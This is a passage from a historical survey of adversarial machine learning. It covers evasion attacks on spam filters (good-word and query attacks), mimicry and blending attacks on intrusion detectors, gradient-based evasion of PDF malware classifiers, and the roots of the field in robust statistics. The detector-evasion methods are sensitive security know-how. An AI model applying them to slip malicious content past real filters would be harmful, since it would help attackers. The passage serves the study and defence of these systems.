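minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to total drop in log odds ≥ gap(x)

Here gap(x) is the amount by which the message's score exceeds the threshold. This is the minimum-distance attack, with distance measured by the cost of the changes instead of by a norm. The spammer disguises the message only if doing so costs less than a delivered message earns.

When every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer can add the words that lower the score most until it is low enough. The problem is harder when penalties vary. Suppose the penalty is the number of letters added, and the spammer has to lower the score by 3. One four-letter word lowers it by 2, a seven-letter word by 3, and another four-letter word by 1. The first word lowers the score most per letter, but a spammer who starts with it has to add at least eight letters in total, while the seven-letter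 word would be enough alone. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that there is no known method that is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the log odds to whole steps, which let them find the lowest-penalty way to achieve each possible drop by considering one feature at a time and reusing earlier results.

The owner responds by adjusting the filter to work backwards. Given a message that looks innocent, the adjusted filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it, and uses the total in place of the ordinary probability of seeing that message as spam. In the toy example, every spam message with "pills", "free" and "the" will also contain "attached" and "meeting", because the spammer adds whichever is missing. The filter therefore no longer treats those two words as rare in such spam, though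 they are still rare in legitimate mail. The odds that the disguised message is spam go from 5 to 4 against to 4,000 to 1 in favour.

They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the penalty at 10, the filters missed this many of the 481:

| Spammer's method | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
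| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter went from catching about four-fifths of the spam to catching none. The adjusted filter restored the original performance against added text and recovered most of it against synonyms. It also wrongly blocked at most one legitimate message, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

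The recovery depends on the spammer behaving exactly as the owner expects. In the toy example, no spammer would send the pills message without its disguise, so the adjusted filter assigns it no chance of being spam and delivers it. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that this benefits legitimate mail that looks like spam, which now gets through. But a spammer who learned of the adjustment could stop disguising messages.

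Dalvi and colleagues also had the two sides play repeatedly, with the spammer modelling each new filter as naive Bayes. The contest never settled, and the filter owner's average payoff alternated between two values. Once spammers had used a set of good words, those words became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them. After a round without them, the filter again treated the words as signs of legitimate mail.

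### What an attacker can learn by asking

This game assumes that the spammer knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and instead studied an attacker who learns about the filter by querying it. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can send any other message to a test account to see whether it gets through. Researchers also developed query attacks against watermark detectors.

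They define the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any input that the classifier labels innocent:

MAC(c, a) = min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0

Here c(x) = 0 means classifier c lets x through. The cost a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ| is a weighted L1 distance between x and xᵃ, the message the spammer would most like to send. The weight aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit.

A family of classifiers is learnable by queries, in their sense, if one algorithm can take any classifier in the family and find a lowest-cost input that the classifier labels innocent, using a limited number of queries. That number may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. If the algorithm can guarantee only a cost within k times the minimum, the family is k-learnable. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct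 the whole boundary, but some families are still not learnable. For example, if a filter delivers only two possible messages and the attacker already has the higher-cost one, finding the other takes luck or an exponentially long search.

For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek prove that an attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε above zero. The attacker first changes the blocked message into the delivered one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips, which shows that the last feature changed has a non-zero weight. A binary search along that feature then finds a point very close to the boundary. The attacker moves a known distance away from the boundary and measures how much each other feature must change to flip the verdict. In the two-feature filter used earlier, g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 4, a message that needs a reduction of 1 in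 x₁ would need a reduction of 2 in x₂, so the second weight is half the first.

Once the attacker knows the approximate weights, they return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. This is the L1 solution from the toy filter, except that features can now differ in cost. The procedure needs few queries because each query in a search halves the error, so ten more queries reduce it about a thousandfold.

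That method fails when each feature is a word that is either present or absent, because a word can't be partly added. Even finding out whether a given word can affect the classification can be NP-hard. A word with a tiny weight changes the classification only if some combination of the other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination is as hard as picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total.

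Lowd and Meek nevertheless prove that when every change counts equally, their algorithm makes at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the delivered message and treats it as a list of changes to the ideal spam. It drops every change it can without getting the message blocked, then tries to replace any two changes with a single new one, and repeats until neither step works.

To see why the result is at most twice the minimum, suppose the best disguise takes 10 changes and the algorithm is stuck at 21. It cannot drop any of them, so any 20 of the 21 fail to lower the score enough. Split those 20 into ten pairs, and at least one pair must supply less than a tenth of the required drop. The best disguise achieves the drop with ten changes, so at least one of them supplies a tenth or more. Putting that change in place of the weak pair would have kept the message deliverable,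 so the algorithm was not stuck after all. (The full proof also allows for changes that the two disguises share.)

They tried the algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. An attacker with a dictionary of 23,000 words typically needed 23 changes to get a message past naive Bayes and 10 to get one past maximum entropy. The median number of changes was no more than 17% above the minimum and the worst was 50% above it, both well within the guarantee.

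The attack needed many queries, with a median of 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Limiting the search to 1,000 common words cut these to 25,000 and 10,000. The figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's classification.

### How many good words it takes

In a companion paper of the same year, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek asked the more practical question of how many words a spammer must add to get half of currently blocked spam delivered.

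Adding random dictionary words made a spam message more likely to be caught, because so much spam already contained random words that the filters associated them with spam. Common English words helped, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best method without querying the filter was to pick words that are frequent in ordinary writing, such as Reuters news stories from 1987, and rare in spam.

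A spammer who can query the filter can do much better. The simpler of two methods, "first-N", finds a message that the filter only just blocks, adds each dictionary word to it in turn, and keeps the words that get it delivered. "Best-N" also ranks these good words by testing them against bad ones. If the filter delivers the barely blocked message with one good word and one bad word added, the good word must outweigh the bad one.

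| Method | Words needed, naive Bayes (queries) | Words needed, maximum entropy (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Nine words is a small change to an e-mail. Sending 69,000 test messages to build the list is easily worthwhile for a spammer who wants to reach ten million mailboxes behind the same filter, but not if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

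The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. When they added up to 100 good words to each spam message, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam with the first-N words and 87% less with the best-N words. Maximum entropy blocked over 99% less with either list. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters performed about as well as before the attack, and often slightly better. However, the new test used words from the same lists as the retraining. Goodfellow and colleagues' training on adversarial digits nine years later had a similar limitation. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

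### Boundaries that are not flat

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2012) extended the theory beyond linear classifiers. The extended theory requires only that one of the two classes be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the class stays inside it. A linear classifier meets this condition, and so does an intrusion detector that accepts everything within a sphere around normal traffic and flags the rest.

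When the blocked class is convex and the cost is L1, the attacker can rule out a whole region by testing only its corners. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal message, with two corners for each feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, it must also block everything between them, so any message that gets through costs more than C. If it lets a corner through, the attacker has found a message that works at cost C. Either way, the attacker has a new bound on the minimum cost and can next try a C between the two bounds.

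With 1,000 features, each test takes at most 2,000 queries. If the first bounds differ by a factor of 1,024 and the attacker wants to get within 10% of the minimum, seven tests, or at most 14,000 queries, are enough. By contrast, the number of queries needed to map a general convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features. Nelson and colleagues therefore stress that near-optimal evasion doesn't require reverse engineering. They also prove that evasion under L1 costs is efficient when the innocent class is the convex one, and one of their algorithms evades linear classifiers with fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's.

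Their attacker can submit any point in feature space, which a real spammer often cannot do. The guarantees also don't cover neural networks in general, because a network's classes can have any shape.

### Spreading the weight

If adding any word takes the same effort, the number of words a spammer needs is at least the gap between the message's score and the filter's threshold, divided by the largest weight on any innocent word. One defence, which Kolcz and Teo (2009) pursued in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, is therefore to keep the weights as even as possible, so that a few words cannot decide how a message is classified.

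Suppose a filter gives ten innocent words weights that add up to −5, and a spam message scores 2.9 above the threshold. If two of the words have weights of −2 and −1 and the other eight have −0.25 each, the spammer can get the message through by adding the first two. If all ten have weights of −0.5, the total is the same, but the spammer has to add six words.

Lowd and Meek had already found evidence for this. Their maximum entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but its most negative weight was nearly five times as large, and attackers needed far fewer words to get spam past it. When they retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and they warned that strengthening the penalty further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail. The warning makes sense, because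 a word that separates spam from legitimate mail well should have a large weight if nobody is attacking.

Others tried different ways to even out the weights. Globerson and Roweis (2006) took a minimax approach, training classifiers to withstand the deletion of whichever features would hurt them most. *Multiple Classifier Systems under Attack* (2010) tested whether combining many linear filters, each trained on a random sample of the messages or of the features, would even out the weights. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* later argued that the best way to penalise weights depends on the kind of attack. Evenly spread weights are a good defence against a spammer who changes a few words, but they do little against someone who can change every feature slightly.

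### The reader can see the words

Padded spam fails the narrower definition of an adversarial example because a recipient can see the added words. The usual reply is that a spammer has to preserve the sales pitch but has no need to hide the added words. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, had called the message the spammers' "Achilles heel" because they could disguise everything else but still had to deliver it. Good-word attacks get around this by leaving the pitch in place and changing what surrounds it. Dalvi's and Lowd's papers both model this mathematically, with a larger penalty for changes that spoil the pitch more.

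Some disguises do weaken the spammer's message. The same Python mailing-list reply described spam sent as an answer to the recipient's own public post, quoting the post in full. The post contains many words that the recipient's filter associates with legitimate mail, so the spam gets through, but the writer thought it made a poor advertisement. Spammers also tried to keep padding out of sight. FitzGerald (2004), in *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, wrote that those who used ordinary text as filler had to put it in a really small font so that it didn't interfere with the message.

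The reply is therefore convincing for an attack on a spam filter. It is less convincing as an answer to Goodfellow's puzzle about pictures that look identical, because anyone would expect a filter that counts words to classify a message differently when its words change.

Image spam was closer to later adversarial examples. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where word filters couldn't read it. Filter owners responded with programs that recognised known spam images or extracted the text, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. According to Biggio and Roli, the noise resembled the patterns in CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs. People could still read the advertisements, but the text-extraction programs often could not. However, the noise was easy to see, and spammers added it at random instead of calculating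 it from a model's weights.

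## Intrusion and malware detection: evasion from 2002 to the gradient attack of 2013

An intrusion detection system watches a computer or a network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Some look for signatures, which are fixed patterns from known attacks, and an attacker can evade them by varying the attack slightly. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, called this "child's play" and turned to anomaly detectors. Like spam filters, these detectors learn from data. They learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it.

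An intrusion disguised to get past such a detector is an adversarial example under the broader definition. Wagner and Soto's paper appeared two years before the spam papers that Biggio and Roli treat as the start of the field, though Biggio and Roli mention one earlier attack on fingerprint readers using fake fingerprints. Other researchers had also described ways to evade network detectors before 2002. This work lacked a general way to compute the disguise, and there was none for classifiers with curved boundaries until 2013.

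### Imitating normal behaviour

Wagner and Soto tested pH, a detector that Somayaji and Forrest had modelled on the human immune system. It records a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. During training, pH stores every run of six consecutive calls that the program makes in normal use. Afterwards it compares each new run of six with the stored runs and counts those that match none of them. The idea is that an attacker who takes over a mail program will make it do things in an order that mail programs never do.

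A mimicry attack does the same harm through a sequence of calls that the detector accepts. A simpler detector might store runs of two calls. If a program's normal activity is A B C D A C, the detector stores AB, BC, CD, DA and AC. An attacker who needs B followed by D will trigger an alarm, because BD isn't stored. If C doesn't interfere with the attack, the attacker can use B C D instead, and the detector finds nothing unusual because BC and CD are both stored.

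Wagner and Soto put this in terms of two sets. Let A be the set of all sequences that the detector accepts and M the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal, including the padded ones. A mimicry attack exists exactly when

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

Both sets can be very large, but a detector that looks only at the last six calls is a finite-state machine, one that tracks only a limited number of situations. Such a machine can also recognise the set of padded versions of an attack. Textbook algorithms can find a sequence in both sets, or prove that there is none, in polynomial time. For pH, the search took less than a second.

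Their first search found nothing because the original attack used calls that the target program never made in normal use. They rewrote the attack by hand to do similar harm with other calls, searched again, and found a sequence in which every run of six calls was already in the store, so a more sensitive alarm wouldn't have helped. They confirmed this by running the sequence through a second program, but they didn't build a working attack. The work took a few hours of alternating hand edits and automatic search.

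The disguise worked because pH checked only the order of calls over a short stretch, and ignored what the calls acted on and whether they had any effect. The attacker also didn't need to see the store itself. Wagner and Soto argued that machines running the same software should have similar stores, so the attacker could examine several such machines and use only the runs they had in common. Surrogate models rely on the same reasoning, although Wagner and Soto didn't test it.

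Unlike later attacks, the 2002 version has no measure of size and no score to lower. A sequence only has to belong to both sets, and all sequences that do are equally good.

### Matching the statistics

In 2006 Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, applied mimicry to a network detector that did compute a score. The detector, PAYL, counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a packet, the unit in which networks carry data. It then compares the counts with those for normal packets of the same length:

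score = Σᵢ |p(i) − m(i)| / (s(i) + α)

Here p(i) is the share of the packet's bytes that have value i, m(i) is the average share in normal packets, and s(i) is how much that share usually varies. The constant α prevents division by zero. Ordinary web requests consist mostly of printable characters, while attack code contains many unprintable bytes, so an attack normally scores high.

Attackers already had tools for "polymorphic" attacks, which change their appearance with every copy so that no signature fits them all. The copies differed from one another but still didn't look like ordinary traffic, so PAYL detected them. A blending attack also re-encodes and pads its contents until its byte counts match those of normal traffic. PAYL has no defence against this because byte counts don't show what the bytes do.

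Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on fourteen days of web traffic to their own department, more than 4.3 million packets, and gave the attacker only the traffic of a fifteenth day. The attacker used this traffic to build an "artificial profile", what would now be called a surrogate model, with the same algorithm that PAYL uses. For the three packet lengths they tested, the profile settled after only 8 to 14 packets, or 18 to 40 for a version of PAYL that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes.

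They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know PAYL's alarm threshold. An attacker who doesn't know it has a reason to push the score as low as possible instead of stopping just below the threshold. The maximum-confidence attack is based on similar reasoning.

The attack evaded both versions of PAYL. For packets of 1,460 bytes, the existing polymorphic tool never scored below 355 on single bytes. The blended attack scored below 74.5, a threshold so strict that a tenth of normal packets would also have set off the alarm. Counting pairs of bytes was only slightly better for the defender. Finding a perfect match for the pairs by swapping one byte for another is NP-hard, but the attacker needed only an approximate match, because normal packets also scored high on pairs and the threshold had to allow for them. Fogla and colleagues suggested that the defender instead count pairs of bytes a secret,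 randomly chosen distance apart, so that the attacker wouldn't know which statistics to match, but they had only preliminary results.

### A vocabulary for attacks on learning

By 2006 people had attacked spam filters, intrusion detectors and watermark detectors, but they had no common way to describe what they were doing. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed one. They classified an attack along three axes:

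| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker alters the training data | Exploratory: the attacker leaves training alone |
| Specificity | Targeted: one input or a few | Indiscriminate: any input that will serve |
| Violation | Integrity: malicious inputs pass as normal | Availability: errors make the system unusable |

In this scheme, evasion is an exploratory integrity attack, and this includes good-word attacks on spam filters, mimicry and blending. The review of earlier work in "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" covers spam filters and watermark detectors but doesn't mention mimicry. Poisoning a filter until it rejects ordinary mail is a causative availability attack. Graham-Cumming had used "poisoning" for both kinds of attack, and the first axis separates them.

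Barreno and colleagues also pointed out that learning algorithms usually assume stationarity, meaning that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data, and that an attacker has a strong incentive to violate this assumption. They explicitly assumed, as is standard in security, that the attacker knows which algorithm the defender uses.

They gave no method for finding an evasion, however. The one attack they analysed mathematically is a poisoning attack, on a detector that accepts everything inside a sphere around the average of its training data and then retrains on whatever it has accepted. If the detector starts with N honest training points, an attacker who wants to drag the centre by D times the sphere's radius must add at least

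N(e^D − 1)

points. With 1,000 honest points, that is about 1,700 points to move the centre by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three.

They left open whether evasion attacks become trivial for an attacker who fully knows the system. They saw one reason to doubt it. Some classifiers map each input into an abstract space and separate the classes there, and an attacker who knows the boundary in that space might still find it computationally hard to construct an input on the wrong side.

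Later security work kept the scheme, mostly under the names evasion and poisoning. Biggio and Roli's version also distinguishes attackers who want a particular wrong class from those who will accept any wrong class. Intrusion detectors and spam filters had not needed this distinction because they used two classes, so each input had only one wrong class.

### A detector that seemed safe

In 2013, work on detecting malicious PDF files appeared to provide good evidence for Barreno and colleagues' doubt. A PDF file is a hierarchy of connected objects, and malicious files tend to arrange these objects differently from legitimate ones. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, Šrndić and Laskov (2013) trained classifiers on these differences. They worked with about 600,000 real files and also tested how well the method resisted evasion. Their strongest attack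 evaded a non-linear classifier on only 0.025% of the samples, and they attributed this to the classifier's non-linearity.

This was a reasonable guess at the time. The theoretical work by Lowd and Meek and by Nelson and colleagues covered only linear classifiers and classifiers with one convex class, so nobody had a general attack on anything more complicated. But the failure of a weak attack is not evidence that a classifier is secure.

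Detectors that rely on a file's structure also had a weakness that no choice of classifier would fix. In *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) described "reverse mimicry", in which the attacker hides malicious content inside a legitimate file instead of making a malicious file look legitimate. The file's structure therefore stays mostly normal. They report that this attack, which does not use gradients, easily defeated several PDF detectors.

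### The gradient attack

Later in 2013, Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, published an attack that works on any classifier with a differentiable discriminant function g(x), linear or not. They took the idea of descending the gradient from Golland's "discriminative direction", a 2002 technique unrelated to security. In their maximum-confidence problem, the attacker lowers g(x) as far as the budget d_max allows. This requires the input gradient, which Biggio and colleagues derived for three kinds of classifier.

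For a linear classifier the gradient is just the weights, and the formula for a neural network with one hidden layer appears at the start of this history. Their third case was the support vector machine (SVM), which scores an input by comparing it with stored training examples:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 if stored example xᵢ is malicious and −1 if it is legitimate, and αᵢ is the example's weight. The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. One common choice, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. Its gradient is simple, and so is that of the whole machine:

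∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

Stepping against this gradient moves the attacker's sample away from the malicious examples and towards the legitimate ones, with distant examples having little effect. The attacker never has to invert the mapping into the abstract space, because the kernel's gradient shows which way to move in the original space. Non-linearity therefore doesn't make a classifier hard to attack in the way Barreno and colleagues had suspected.

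The direction can still lead nowhere. Take a made-up machine with one feature, a malicious example at 0, a legitimate one at 4, both with weight 1, and γ = 0.1:

g(x) = exp(−0.1x²) − exp(−0.1(x − 4)²)

The boundary is halfway between them, at x = 2. A malicious input at x = 1 scores 0.50, and the slope there is −0.42, so the attacker increases x and soon crosses the boundary. A malicious input at x = −1 scores 0.82, but the slope there is +0.10, so the attacker decreases x and moves away from both examples. By x = −6 the score has fallen to 0.03, and it approaches zero but never becomes negative. The search fails even though the boundary was only 3 units away in the other direction.

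### The density term

Biggio and colleagues saw this as a general weakness of plain gradient descent. Training controls g only where there are training examples. Elsewhere, g can take almost any value and is often nearly flat. For an attacker using a surrogate, the surrogate and the real classifier may also disagree wherever neither had any data.

Their remedy was to reward the attacker for staying near legitimate examples. The function to minimise becomes

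F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

where the sum runs over n legitimate examples that the attacker knows. The sum estimates how densely legitimate examples are packed around x. The bandwidth h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about density compared with the score. Biggio and colleagues called this the "mimicry" term, after the attacks of Fogla and colleagues, so the link between the two lines of work is on record.

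In the one-feature case, suppose the attacker knows the legitimate example at x = 4 and uses exp(−|x − 4|/10) for the density, with λ = 5. At x = −1 the slope of F is about −0.20, whereas the slope of g alone was +0.10, so the attacker now increases x. The search ends at x = 4, where g is −0.80.

The density term makes the attacker's route less direct, so reaching a given score may require more changes than a successful descent without the term.

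The attacker then runs gradient descent on F instead of g, in steps of fixed length. If a step takes the input further than d_max from the original, the attacker projects it back onto the edge of the permitted region. With d_max = 2 in the one-feature case, projection would hold the input at x = 1, and the classifier would still catch it. For features that take only whole-number values, the attacker chooses the permitted neighbouring point that best lines up with the gradient.

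### Five hundred malicious files

For the main experiment, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web. They randomly split the files into equal training and test sets five times. Each feature was the number of times one of about 100 keywords occurred in a file, and they capped these counts at 100.

Biggio and colleagues allowed keyword counts only to rise, because removing an object can corrupt a PDF file. They measured the distance between two files as the total difference in their keyword counts, so the distance limit, d_max, was the maximum number of keywords the attacker could add. They tried limits up to 50. They set each classifier's threshold to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files. Each test half contained only about 250 legitimate files, so that rate amounts to roughly one file, and small differences between the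 classifiers mean little.

In one version of the test, the attacker knew the classifier perfectly. In the other, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but had to train a surrogate on 100 files labeled by the target classifier, a fifth of the number used to train the target.

An attacker could nearly always evade the linear SVMs by adding 5 to 10 keywords, however strongly training had penalised large weights. Because a linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, the best attack was to add one keyword repeatedly, usually until its count reached the cap, and then move on to the next. This is the L1 solution from the toy spam filter, with a limit on each word.

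SVMs with the RBF kernel were harder to evade, but the attack still succeeded against them. The neural networks appeared much more robust than either kind of SVM. For most malicious files, plain gradient descent on a network stopped after a few steps without finding an evasion.

The cause was flat gradients, which arise because the formula for the network's gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.00005 when g is 0.99995. If a network is nearly certain that a file is malicious, small changes to the file barely move the score, and the gradient is too small to guide the search well. This certainty doesn't protect the network, because the boundary may still be close. An attacker could remove the factor by descending on the weighted sum inside the final sigmoid, which ranks inputs in the same order, but the hidden units also have flat regions.

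Biggio and colleagues used the density term instead. With λ = 500, it gave the attacker a direction to follow even where g was flat, and the attacker evaded the networks far more often. The term also clearly helped against some of the RBF machines. It made the attack less effective against the linear SVMs, since plain descent already took the shortest route.

Most of these attacks worked almost as well with a surrogate as with perfect knowledge. The test somewhat favors attackers, though, because the 100 surrogate files came from the same collection as the rest of the data, and a real attacker's files might differ more from the defender's.

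The experiment also used keyword counts, and Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to produce a PDF file with the counts the attack required. They acknowledged that other features are harder to turn back into a real object, such as the runs of bytes that network detectors measure. The method also does not apply directly to classifiers without a gradient, such as decision trees. For these, they suggested searching with something like the density term.

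Their advice to defenders is to use a classifier that accepts only files close to known legitimate ones. Such a classifier accepts less of the empty space where the attacks ended up. The attacker must then imitate a legitimate file closely, which may be impossible for a file that has to contain a working exploit. This stricter classifier would probably raise more false alarms.

In 2014 a second study by Šrndić and Laskov reversed their earlier finding about non-linear classifiers. The figure of 0.025% had depended more on the attack they used in 2013 than on the classifier. The neural networks in the PDF experiment would also have seemed more robust than they were if Biggio and colleagues had used only plain gradient descent.

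### Turning a 3 into a 7

Biggio and colleagues also ran a small demonstration on MNIST digits, because a reader can see what an attack does to a picture. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, took a 3 that it classified correctly, and altered the image over 500 steps to lower the classifier's score. They limited the total change in grey level (the L1 distance) to 5,000. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, so this is enough to switch about twenty of the 784 pixels fully between black and white, or to change every pixel by about six levels.

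Without the density term, the score fell quickly and the SVM soon classified the image as a 7, though it only weakly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The first result is more interesting for the history of adversarial examples because the attacker changed the classifier's answer without making the image look much like the new class. Biggio and colleagues explained that an attacker trying to evade a detector only needs to make the input sufficiently unlike the malicious class. They didn't try to keep the change too small to see, unlike Szegedy and colleagues, who worked with the same kind of digits a few months later.

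## Statistics and robust optimisation as the source

In principle, a defender can answer every attack described so far by choosing the classifier that does best against the worst changes the attacker could make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained image classifiers this way, with the objective

min over θ of E[ max over r in S of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

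Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, S is the set of perturbations the attacker can use, and E is the average over examples x with labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

Mądry and colleagues write that formulations of this type "have a long history in robust optimization, going back to Wald", citing papers by the statistician Abraham Wald from 1939 and 1945 and a later reprint. They credit Wald with the form of the problem, but don't claim that he thought about altered inputs or that they got the idea from him.

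If the core idea is guarding against the worst data within a stated set, it predates the first papers on beating spam filters by about sixty years.

### Wald's worst case

Wald considered a statistician who must choose a rule for acting on data without knowing the true state of the world. A rule's risk in a given state is its average loss if that state is true. The minimax rule has the smallest maximum risk over a specified set of states.

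Suppose a statistician sees h heads in four tosses of a coin that may be biased, and wants to estimate the probability p of heads. The obvious estimate is h/4. Its risk, or expected squared error, is p(1 − p)/4, which is largest for a fair coin, at 1/16. The minimax estimate, which makes the largest risk as small as possible, is (h + 1)/6. It pulls the obvious estimate towards a half, and its risk is 1/36 whatever p is. But the obvious estimate is more accurate when p is below about 0.13 or above about 0.87.

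In Wald's problem, the state of the world is unknown but fixed and nobody tampers with the data, so the maximum is outside the average over the data. The 2017 objective puts the maximum inside the average, because the attacker sees each example before changing it.

The two forms are closely related, because letting an attacker change each example separately has the same effect as letting nature choose a single rule for how to move every possible example. Each such rule produces a new distribution of data, and the highest loss the attacker can cause is the loss under the worst of these distributions. The 2017 objective is therefore mathematically a minimax problem of Wald's kind, with an unusual set of states that someone still had to devise.

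### One bad observation

In 1964 Peter Huber applied minimax reasoning to data that are partly wrong. His model says that most observations come from a normal distribution but a share η of them come from some other, unknown distribution:

F = (1 − η)G + ηH

The statistician has normally distributed data with some contamination and wants an estimate of the centre that does well under the worst contamination. Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), found that the most robust estimators lie between the mean and the median. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (2001), took a similar minimax approach that also allows for asymmetric contamination.

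The five observations 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a mean and median of 10. If someone records the 12 as 112, the mean rises to 30, while the median stays at 10. An estimator of Huber's type treats nearby observations as the mean does, but counts any observation more than, say, 3 units from the estimate as if it were exactly 3 units away. It gives 10.25 here, and would still give 10.25 if the bad value were a million.

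Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's article the founding paper of its field, because it gave the first general mathematical definitions of a model that holds only approximately. Hampel's own contribution, in 1974, was the influence function, which measures how fast an estimate T moves as a tiny share of the data moves to a point x:

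IF(x) = limit, as η → 0, of [T((1 − η)F + ηδₓ) − T(F)] / η

The symbol δₓ stands for a distribution with all its weight at x. The influence of x on the mean is the distance between them, so it has no upper limit. Its influence on the median of a normal distribution is never more than about 1.25 standard deviations. If 1% of the data sit 100 standard deviations away, the mean moves by one standard deviation and the median by about a hundredth of one.

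The influence function and the input gradient are both derivatives that show which change to the data would do the most damage. But the influence function measures how the fitted estimate responds to new data, whereas the input gradient is computed with the fitted model held fixed.

### Errors chosen by an adversary

Huber's contamination can be as harmful as possible, but no adversary chooses it in response to what the statistician does. Loh (2023), in the lectures *Robust statistics*, lists adversarial contamination under "modern perspectives", separately from the work of Huber and Hampel. By the mid-1980s, theoretical computer scientists had introduced a model with such an adversary. This line of research is still active, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) traces the model to Leslie Valiant's 1985 work.

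Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988; journal version 1993), worked out how much malicious error a learning algorithm can tolerate. In Valiant's basic model, the algorithm receives randomly drawn examples with correct labels and must produce, with high probability, a rule whose error rate is below a chosen level α, whatever distribution the examples come from. In the malicious version, each example has probability η of coming from an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution and the algorithm's current internal state.

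No algorithm can reach error α in general if the adversary controls a share of the examples as large as

η = α / (1 + α)

*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states the upper limit in this form. Kearns and Li prove such bounds with the "method of induced distributions", in which the adversary makes two different target concepts produce identical data.

In a simplified case, there are only two kinds of input. The common kind makes up 90% of honest examples, and the learner knows its label. The rare kind makes up 10%, and the learner doesn't know whether its label is positive or negative. The adversary supplies 100 of 1,100 examples, all of the rare kind and all with the wrong label. The 1,000 honest examples include about 100 of the rare kind with the right label. The learner therefore sees about 100 rare examples with each label, and would see the same if the opposite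 label were correct. It can only guess, however much data or computing power it has, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of 10%. Here α is 10% and η is 100/1,100, or about 9.1%, as in the formula.

Random errors do far less harm than chosen ones. Angluin and Laird studied labels that flip at random, and their model allows any flip rate below a half. Szegedy and colleagues later found that random noise in images also does less harm than chosen perturbations.

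### Training data or test inputs

Huber's bad observations and Kearns and Li's malicious examples corrupt the data used to compute an estimate or learn a rule, which security researchers would call poisoning. Kearns and Li measure the final error on honest examples, so their adversary has no role once training ends. Both models also allow unlimited changes to a few data points, whereas the adversarial images of 2013 involved tiny changes to nearly every pixel of one input.

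Those who trace adversarial examples to statistics and robust optimisation can answer that minimax reasoning doesn't depend on which data the adversary alters. The problem keeps its form when a set of altered inputs replaces the set of corrupted samples. They can also point out that a median is a fixed function of its data, so someone who adds a false value to the sample changes the input to a fixed function, as an evasion attack does.

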